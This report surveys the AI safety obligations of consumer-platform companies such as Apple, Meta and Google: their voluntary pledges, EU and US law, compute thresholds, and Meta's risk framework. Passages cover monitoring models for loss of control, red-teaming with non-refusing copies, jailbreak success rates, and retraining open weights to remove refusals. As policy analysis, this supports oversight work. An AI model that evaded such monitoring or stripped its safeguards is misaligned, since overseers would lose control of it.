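# Safety obligations of large consumer-platform companies that develop or deploy AI models

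## The companies and the rules that apply to them

Consumer-platform companies are firms whose main business is devices, an operating system, a social network, search or a shop for the general public, and which also build or distribute AI models. They include Apple, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung and X. Most train some of their models and buy others. Some of their safety obligations are voluntary promises, made in joint pledges to governments and in documents they publish about how they test their models. Legislatures have imposed others by law, most notably in the European Union, California, New York, South Korea and China.

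Much writing on AI safety is about dedicated frontier developers rather than consumer-platform companies. The main business of a frontier developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is training the most capable general models of the day (frontier models). When Anthropic trains a model and offers it in its own app, there is little doubt about who is responsible. On a phone or a social network, the work is often split. One company trains the model, another gives the assistant its name and character, and a third may own the app store where the user found it. It helps to know which of these jobs a company does before asking which rules apply to it.

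### Four roles

The first job is training. A model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine its output, and training adjusts them by running the model over large amounts of text, images or other data. The company that trains the model chooses the data and can test for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company has access.

Building a product on a model is separate from developing the model. The product's builder adds standing instructions, filters, tools such as web search or calendar access, and a brand. People often confuse the product with the model because the two can share a name. Lovejoy (2026) points out in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that Google uses "Gemini" for both a series of models and the assistant on Android phones. Apple's Siri AI also draws on Gemini models, but it is a different product and behaves differently.

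The operator runs the service where people use the product, such as a social network, search page or chat site. It holds the accounts, can learn how old users say they are and whether a harmful image is spreading, and can delete the image or suspend the account. A company that only trained the model often has none of this information.

Finally, a company can distribute AI products that other firms made, through an app store, a preinstalled assistant or a cloud catalogue of models. A distributor controls access to a product through its platform, even if it wrote none of the code. Apple and Google together account for roughly 5 billion active phones, about 427 million of them subject to EU regulation, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has used a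 competition law, the Digital Markets Act, to order Google to give rival AI agents broader access to Android by July 2027. Google and Apple object that opening their systems could harm privacy.

The table places nine companies in these roles as of December 2026. The entries are examples and leave out a good deal.

| Company | Trains models | Builds products | Runs services | Distributes other firms' AI |
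|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple Foundation Models, with Google | Siri AI, Apple Intelligence | iOS and its own AI servers | App Store |
| Meta | Llama and other models | Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | App store for its headsets |
| Google | Gemini | Gemini assistant, AI answers in Search | Search, YouTube, Android | Google Play, Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | MAI and Phi models | Copilot, which also uses OpenAI's models | Windows, Bing, LinkedIn | Azure, Microsoft Store |
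| Amazon | Nova | Alexa+, which also uses Anthropic's models | Amazon's shop, Echo speakers | Bedrock, a cloud catalogue of models |
| Samsung | Gauss | Galaxy AI, which also uses Google's models | Galaxy phones | Galaxy Store, preinstalled assistants |
| X with xAI (both part of SpaceX) | Grok models | Grok assistant | X | Little |
| Anthropic | Claude models | Claude apps, Claude Code | Claude's own site and apps | Directory of outside tools for Claude |
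| OpenAI | GPT models | ChatGPT, Codex | ChatGPT | Other developers' apps inside ChatGPT |

Apple's first cell needs explanation because Apple describes its current generation as five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device and three on servers, and the most capable runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The models may therefore have more than one trainer, and a law that assigns duties to the trainer has to specify how those duties apply when two firms share the work.

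The categories of platform and developer also overlap. Google owns Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier laboratories, so a rule for frontier developers also applies to a search and phone company. OpenAI began as a developer and has become more like a platform. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported that it passed 1 billion active users in August 2026, less than four years after launching ChatGPT. By late September, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion and had invited outside developers to launch their products directly inside ChatGPT (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). That makes it a distributor, with some of the power Apple has to decide which products enter its App Store. This report still treats OpenAI as a dedicated frontier developer because training models is its main business, although its audience is comparable to a platform's.

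### Rules on models and rules on services

A safety rule can apply to a company because of the models it trained or because of the people its service reaches.

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known rules of the first sort. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The duties for these models fall on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act presumes that these models pose "systemic risk", meaning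 large-scale harm from their high-end abilities. The main test for that presumption is how much computation went into training, regardless of the number of users, so a model with a few hundred business customers can meet it.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, the European Commission can designate a service as a very large online platform or search engine if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A service does not have to contain an AI model to qualify. The Commission's first round of designations, in April 2023, covered 17 platforms and two search engines. Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* lists Facebook, Instagram, Twitter (now X), Amazon's marketplace, Google Search and Bing among them.

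On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT, made by the model developer OpenAI, as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026), the Commission reasoned that people put questions to ChatGPT and it answers them, in some cases after searching online. Reddit and Roblox were classed as very large online platforms because their users spread third-party content to the public, which is not mainly what a chatbot does. The designations brought the total to 28 services and gave OpenAI four months to meet its new duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, which in the Digital Services Act, unlike in the AI Act, means illegal content, harm to minors and to users' wellbeing, and effects on fundamental rights, elections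 and public security.

So a company that licenses a model and offers it to 50 million Europeans on its social network can have heavy duties as a service but none as the model's provider. A laboratory that trains an enormous model and sells it to a few banks is in the opposite position. OpenAI has both kinds of duties.

The separation is only partial. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training fell below the computation threshold, because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and impact depends partly on reach. Other duties depend on neither training computation nor reach. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, such as sorting job applicants, so a small firm with a small model can fall under them.

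### Training compute

Several laws measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training took. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for ordinary large language models, drawn from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues:

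C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing one token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations.

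Take a hypothetical phone model with 3 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. The parameter count is realistic, since Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion; the token count is an assumption. The estimate is

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

The lowest threshold in use is 10^23. The Commission treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The phone model exceeds the threshold by a factor of 1.8, so it would still be above it after allowing for the Commission's 30% margin of error. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold by July 2025.

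The next threshold, 10^25, is where the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the phone model would need about 56 times more compute to reach it. California and New York set their line for frontier models at 10^26, about 560 times more. Turning the formula round gives the number of parameters a model needs to reach each line:

| Threshold | With 10 trillion tokens | With 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
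| 10^23 | 1.7 billion | 0.56 billion |
| 10^25 | 167 billion | 56 billion |
| 10^26 | 1.7 trillion | 560 billion |

A model of 1.7 trillion parameters would take up over 800 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far too much for an ordinary phone. The 3-billion-parameter model could not reach 10^26 operations through more training data either, because it would need about 5,600 trillion tokens. A company that trains only models of this size will stay below the upper thresholds no matter how many phones they are installed on.

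The formula gives training data as much weight as model size, which produces odd results near the lower threshold of 10^23. In the Commission's own examples, a 3.8-billion-parameter model falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23.

The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. If training is equally sparse, the active number is the better one to use, and the estimate for 10 trillion tokens would be at most 2.4 × 10^23 rather than 1.2 × 10^24. A company can avoid the issue by estimating from hardware use instead, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed, and the share of that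 speed actually achieved. In the Commission's example, an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train at 50% utilisation has an estimate of about 10^23.

The rules on which compute to include in the total matter more than the choice of method, particularly for companies that train their models on the outputs of another company's model. For the systemic-risk test, the Commission counts cumulative compute, including any used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But when a smaller model is trained on a parent model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, the developer need not count the compute used to train the parent. Apple executive Amar Subramanya described four of Apple's models as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None'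 of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). On the Commission's reading, the totals for those models would exclude the compute Google used to train Gemini but include the compute used to generate the outputs. The total can therefore considerably understate how capable a distilled model is.

Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability at the top of the scale. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passes on a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used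 more, which seems right. A threshold of 10^26 may then still apply to a leading developer through its biggest model, but it could miss other models from the same company that were among the most capable in the world when released.

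## The White House and Seoul pledges

Twenty-six companies and institutes signed one or both of two sets of voluntary safety promises between July 2023 and February 2025. They made one set to the White House and the other to the British and South Korean governments, in connection with a summit in Seoul. Neither carries a penalty for breaking it. Apple signed only the White House promises, and Samsung signed only the Seoul ones.

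### The eight White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments meant to ensure their AI products are safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024. Axios noted that it was then looking to combine the iPhone with AI.

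The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contain eight promises:

1. Red-team models, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Signers do this in-house and with outside experts, and look for help with weapons or cyberattacks, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
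3. Protect unreleased model weights (another word for parameters) from outside attackers and from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, protect privacy and protect children.
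8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand it.

Five of these promises (red-teaming, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarking and public reports) apply only to models "in scope", and the White House changed the scope between rounds. In July 2023 the scope covered generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A phone model with 3 billion parameters, the size of Apple's smaller one, would be far less powerful than that, so a company could install it on a billion phones with no red-teaming and no public report without breaking these promises.

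The September 2023 text covers a signer's new model only if it is "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This widened the pledge for companies behind the leaders, whose best new model now counts even if several rivals have better ones. The pledge still leaves out most of the models a device maker ships. If a company's strongest model runs on servers, a new model that runs on phones is out of scope as long as it is weaker than the server model, however many people use it.

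It is less clear whether the pledges cover licensed models. The September clause compares a new model with the best one the signer has produced, but does not specify who must have trained the new one. Read literally, the clause would cover a licensed model that outperforms the signer's own. A signer could reply that "new models" means its own models, and that it cannot protect weights it never holds. Neither wording specifies who would settle the question.

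Dedicated AI developers can use the same gap. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

### Scoring the signers

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House commitments. The researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signers had met them. They counted only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on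 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points). Every signer received two of those points, one for reporting what its models can do and one for membership of a US government consortium on AI safety. Apple earned its other two for advancing safety research and privacy.

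Model weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies, including Apple and Meta, scored zero on it. The average is 23% elsewhere in the paper, because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but zero in the summary.

The table breaks the results down by commitment. The two middle columns are averages calculated from the paper's scores.

| Commitment | All 16 signers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI | Apple |
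|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Weight security | 17% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 63% | 100% | 0% |
| Watermarking | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reports | 64% | 79% | 86% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 81% | 63% | 0.5 of the points (50%) |
| Society's challenges | 35% | 58% | 33% | 0% |

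By these scores, consumer platforms kept their promises about as well as AI laboratories did. The five platform companies that signed average 59%, even with Apple's low score included. The five signers whose main business was building models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI) average 56%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all scored well above Cohere's 43%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than those four platforms on red-teaming and security, the promises most closely related to catastrophic risk, but lower on research into societal risks.

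The score also measures disclosure. A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, and only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A company that protected its weights well but did not publish how could therefore score zero. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but for every weight-security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it.

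Apple also had less time, because it signed five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had at least 15 months. The scoring method put Apple at a disadvantage on watermarking. Companies with no audio or image models got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Apple has such models and lost all four points because it showed no evidence of watermarking their output. Without the watermarking indicators, Apple would still score lowest, at 15%, and the next lowest companies would score 27%.

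Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for frontier AI safety, predicts a company's score better than its type of business does. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies have the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. A small part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 points, or about three percentage points, largely for membership. The Forum's *Membership* page still listed the same six in mid-2025, and the Forum announced no new members between then and February 2026. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so a company that mainly deploys other firms' models may be eligible.

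For platforms, the larger weakness of the scores is that they capture little of what happens on a service. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

They partly blame the pledge for this. The White House asked for essentially the same things from companies that do very different jobs, and a promise to secure model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. They recommend that governments write pledges either for individual companies or for each layer of the supply chain, and specify which companies belong to which layer. Their example is a 2024 set of White House commitments against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on duties suited to their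 different platforms. They also want wording precise enough to test, and public progress reports, perhaps six months after signing.

The argument for layers is strongest for operators and distributors, because none of the eight commitments covers which AI apps a store admits or how quickly a social network removes a harmful AI image. The White House text states that responsibilities depend on a company's role but does not assign any on that basis. Apple would belong to several layers, and its zero on weight security would still count against it because it trains models and has weights to protect.

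### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. The 16 original signatories included all seven companies from the first White House round, and Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were Samsung Electronics, xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. Apple was not an original signatory.

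The Seoul pledges go further than the White House ones because they include a condition for stopping. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each signatory to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it will keep its models below them, and describes what it will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

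Signatories also agreed to assess risks before deployment and to give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the framework. They agreed to tell the public how they are implementing it, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. The text then repeats the eight White House promises, nearly item by item, as current best practice. Companies set their own risk thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so one company may tolerate a risk that another would not.

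The commitments are also limited in scope, covering only general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A small phone model does not, so Samsung's signature may bind it to very little for the models it trains itself. Galaxy AI also uses Google's models, and because the commitments cover systems as well as models, an assistant built on a frontier model might count as a frontier system that Samsung deploys. But the promises concern each company's own models and systems (the text uses the word "their"), and it is unclear whether a product built on a supplier's model qualifies.

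More organisations signed before the French summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that Chinese companies accounted for much of the increase. The evaluation group METR indexes the resulting frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 20 signatories. The index includes four companies that were not in the original group (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) but does not include Apple.

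METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, and IBM had published a summary of its existing governance. The other six signatories, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had published no such document, and none of them is a large consumer platform. On this measure too, platforms did no worse than specialist developers.

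### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether the company follows it. The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the developer's description of a model and its safety tests.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) recounts that Google first said the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini gave a different reason, saying that Google considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. However, anyone could use the model for free. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. On 28 April it added a mention of external testers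 without naming them, and a longer report seems to have followed in late June.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties test its models, including Gemini 2.5.

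Neither pledge sets a deadline for a model's report, which weakens the charge that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. The Seoul text requires risk assessment before deployment and public transparency, and PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks. In the White House pledge, companies promised to publish reports for significant new models, and Nolan and Kahn judged that this almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

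PauseAI has a better case on outside testing. Signatories promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. In April, reporters asked Google whether British or American government testers had examined this model, and Google did not answer. It partly answered in its August statement, five months after launch. To close these gaps, the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish reports on a fixed schedule, and name outside testers and the dates of their tests.

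OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the corresponding safety report, and researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as short and lacking in detail.

### Under the Trump administration

President Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' White House promises in place. The companies had said they intended to keep those promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California, New York and the EU have since passed laws that cover some of the same ground, so a company could argue that its promises have lapsed in part, and no one is responsible for deciding whether they have.

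The Seoul commitments do not depend on Washington, but later summits moved away from them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued for putting "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. A year later in New Delhi, AI companies made new voluntary promises to study how people use AI, to inform policy on matters such as jobs, and to evaluate models in more languages and contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concluded that the agenda had shifted from safety to the spread and adoption of AI.

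American companies made new safety promises in agreements with the US government. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Companies may give the government access for testing up to 30 days before public release (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

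Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not yet agreed to such reviews in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to do so. Outsiders have had trouble judging the process. Many of its details were still confidential in August, according to Tucker (2026) in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to empower staff to stop the models from hacking into other systems. They also accepted independent audits and a board-level committee to review internal reports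 on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both earlier pledges, are missing from this one, as are Apple and Samsung.

| Company | White House pledge | Seoul pledge | Frontier framework by December 2025 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No |
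| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Samsung | No | Yes | On-device AI only | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The audits are the main advance on the earlier pledges. The White House signatories promised to involve outside experts in red-teaming, and the Seoul signatories promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but neither group agreed to have an auditor check its internal controls. The Joint Commitment does little for the supply-chain problem, since its four points concern how developers manage their own models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path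 towards self-regulation but found that it left other questions of frontier governance open.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for all four goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to establish minimum standards for oversight. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, attributes that date to the White House in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

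## Safety frameworks at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own safety framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025. Outsiders can learn most from Meta's framework. Meta rewrote it in April 2026 and has since published long reports on how it applied the new version to the models behind Meta AI, the assistant in its apps.

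### How Meta rates a model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only models that Meta classes as "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations. It also qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in one of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. The first version applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that trailed the leaders might never have trained a model it covered.

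The framework has three risk domains. For chemical and biological risks, Meta considers whether a model could help unskilled groups make known weapons, or skilled groups make more dangerous ones. For cybersecurity, it considers cheaper attacks on organisations, automated discovery of serious software flaws, and scams on a scale people could not manage by hand. The second version adds loss of control, which Meta defines by the failure of its current ability to assess a model before release and monitor it in operation. Nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI control of machines such as drones, are subjects for further research and have no thresholds yet.

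Meta's framework covers a harm only if there is a plausible path to it, its effects would be catastrophic, nobody could cause it today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or irreparable. Harm that builds up slowly can fail the last criterion, so the framework excludes much of what critics object to in social networks, including most of the concerns about Meta's chatbots and children. Meta handles such harm through other internal processes.

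Meta rates each model before adding safeguards, and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough:

1. Staff predict the model's abilities and choose comparable models to measure it against. Experts work out how it might contribute to a catastrophe.
2. Testers examine a version without safeguards. They give it tools and plenty of computation, and may use a copy trained never to refuse, to find the most the model could do.
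3. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical".
4. If the rating is high or critical, engineers add safeguards and test them against the kinds of attacker that the planned release would allow.
5. Staff estimate the remaining risk. The executives then approve the release, ask for more safeguards or order more tests.

Under Meta's framework, a model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the framework's threat scenarios. It is "critical" if continued development alone could do so. It is also critical if releasing it would enable an attack that would otherwise be impossible and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting. Meta may release a high or critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

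The cybersecurity rules are the most specific. Testers start with simple hacking exercises, each with a single target and few defences, and give the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category is "moderate or lower" and needs no harder tests. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally "high", and Meta will not deploy it until it has taken harder tests, such as getting through a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

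One success in ten attempts counts as a pass. If a model has probability p of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^10

which reaches 75% when p is about 0.13. A model that solves typical exercises only one time in seven would therefore go on to the harder tests. That is a sensibly low bar for a first screening.

The bar for biological safeguards is also low, which is less reassuring. For example, Meta would require a system to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use common tricks to bypass the safeguards. Meta may raise these figures for riskier models or releases.

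### What changed in the second version

Version 2, dated 7 April 2026, made the high and critical ratings easier to reach. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack depended on it. Under Version 2, the model only has to be a material factor.

Meta's framework now prescribes a softer response to risky models. In its earlier version, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the risk could not be reduced. Meta has since changed the response for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The difference may be small in practice, because Meta still promises not to continue developing a critical model until it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk. But the new wording is further from the Seoul commitments'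 plain promise to stop.

Meta's rules on protecting model weights are similarly loose. For critical models, Meta promises tighter access controls as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The rule for high-risk models has no such qualification, although one would expect a firmer rule for critical models, which are more dangerous.

Two executives at Meta hold most of the power to approve a release, and nobody outside the company can veto one. One passage of Meta's framework lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, and the company is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches anonymously.

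Meta also promised to publish "preparedness reports", which set out a model's risk ratings, test results and safeguards. A report is due when Meta releases a new frontier model trained from scratch, when an update uses substantially more computation or crosses a risk threshold, or when new tools or abilities make an existing model materially more capable in a risk domain. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, for example, covers a variant of an existing model and repeats only the most relevant tests. Meta must publish reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but has no fixed deadline.

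### Controlled deployments

Meta does not have to publish a report before it tries a model on some of its users. The framework calls this a "controlled deployment", in which a small percentage of a product's users get the model before everyone else. A common form is the A/B test, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results.

If the new model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the risk domains than models Meta has already released or tried on users, Meta carries out a preliminary assessment first. If the assessment shows materially higher risk, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before going ahead. It publishes the findings later, in the report on the general release.

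The framework sets no maximum percentage, which matters at Meta's size because one per cent of a service with a billion users is 10 million people. If, for illustration, one user in a million would try to use a model to make a weapon, a start-up that tried its model on 10,000 customers would expect 0.01 such people among them, while Meta would expect ten among 10 million.

A malicious user cannot choose to be in Meta's test group, and Meta can monitor the trial and withdraw the model. A gradual release is also safer than giving an equally untested model to everyone at once. However, Meta alone judges whether the preliminary assessment was thorough enough, and outsiders may not know that the trial is under way.

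Meta used this procedure for its first model under the new framework. According to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta gave a small share of users early versions of the model after preliminary assessments, with chemical and biological safeguards in place. Meta promised to report any relevant incidents and monitoring results from such early deployments of future models.

### Opening the weights

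Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use, and anyone can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The framework therefore requires Meta to test open models against attackers who can retrain them. Testers must also train a copy on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. If Meta opens a previously closed model, it should update the model's report.

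Meta did not test Muse Spark against malicious retraining, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The finding that the model's safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" therefore applies only while Meta controls access to the weights.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, distilled from Muse Spark. The model card, which the software company Unsloth reposted in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, places the model outside the definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer is also far from the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. By the formula for dense models, it would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

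So the framework's rules for releasing model weights openly did not apply to Muse Glimmer. Meta rated it anyway "as a matter of prudence", and found "moderate or lower" risk in all three domains. It tested the model's chemical and biological abilities but inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark's. Muse Glimmer scored well below Muse Spark on a test of practical virology (37.0% against 49.7%), but almost as high on a test of hazardous biological knowledge (86.5% against 88.4%). The virology result supports Meta's decision better, because practical troubleshooting is harder to learn from a textbook than biological facts are.

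Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). That release would be a harder case because its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the high level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. If version 1.2 is at least as capable, Meta would need safeguards that survive retraining, since anyone who holds the weights can easily remove refusals. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported that Meta was also introducing an independent board structure for model releases, which would add an outside check that version 2 of the framework lacks.

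### The Muse Spark reports

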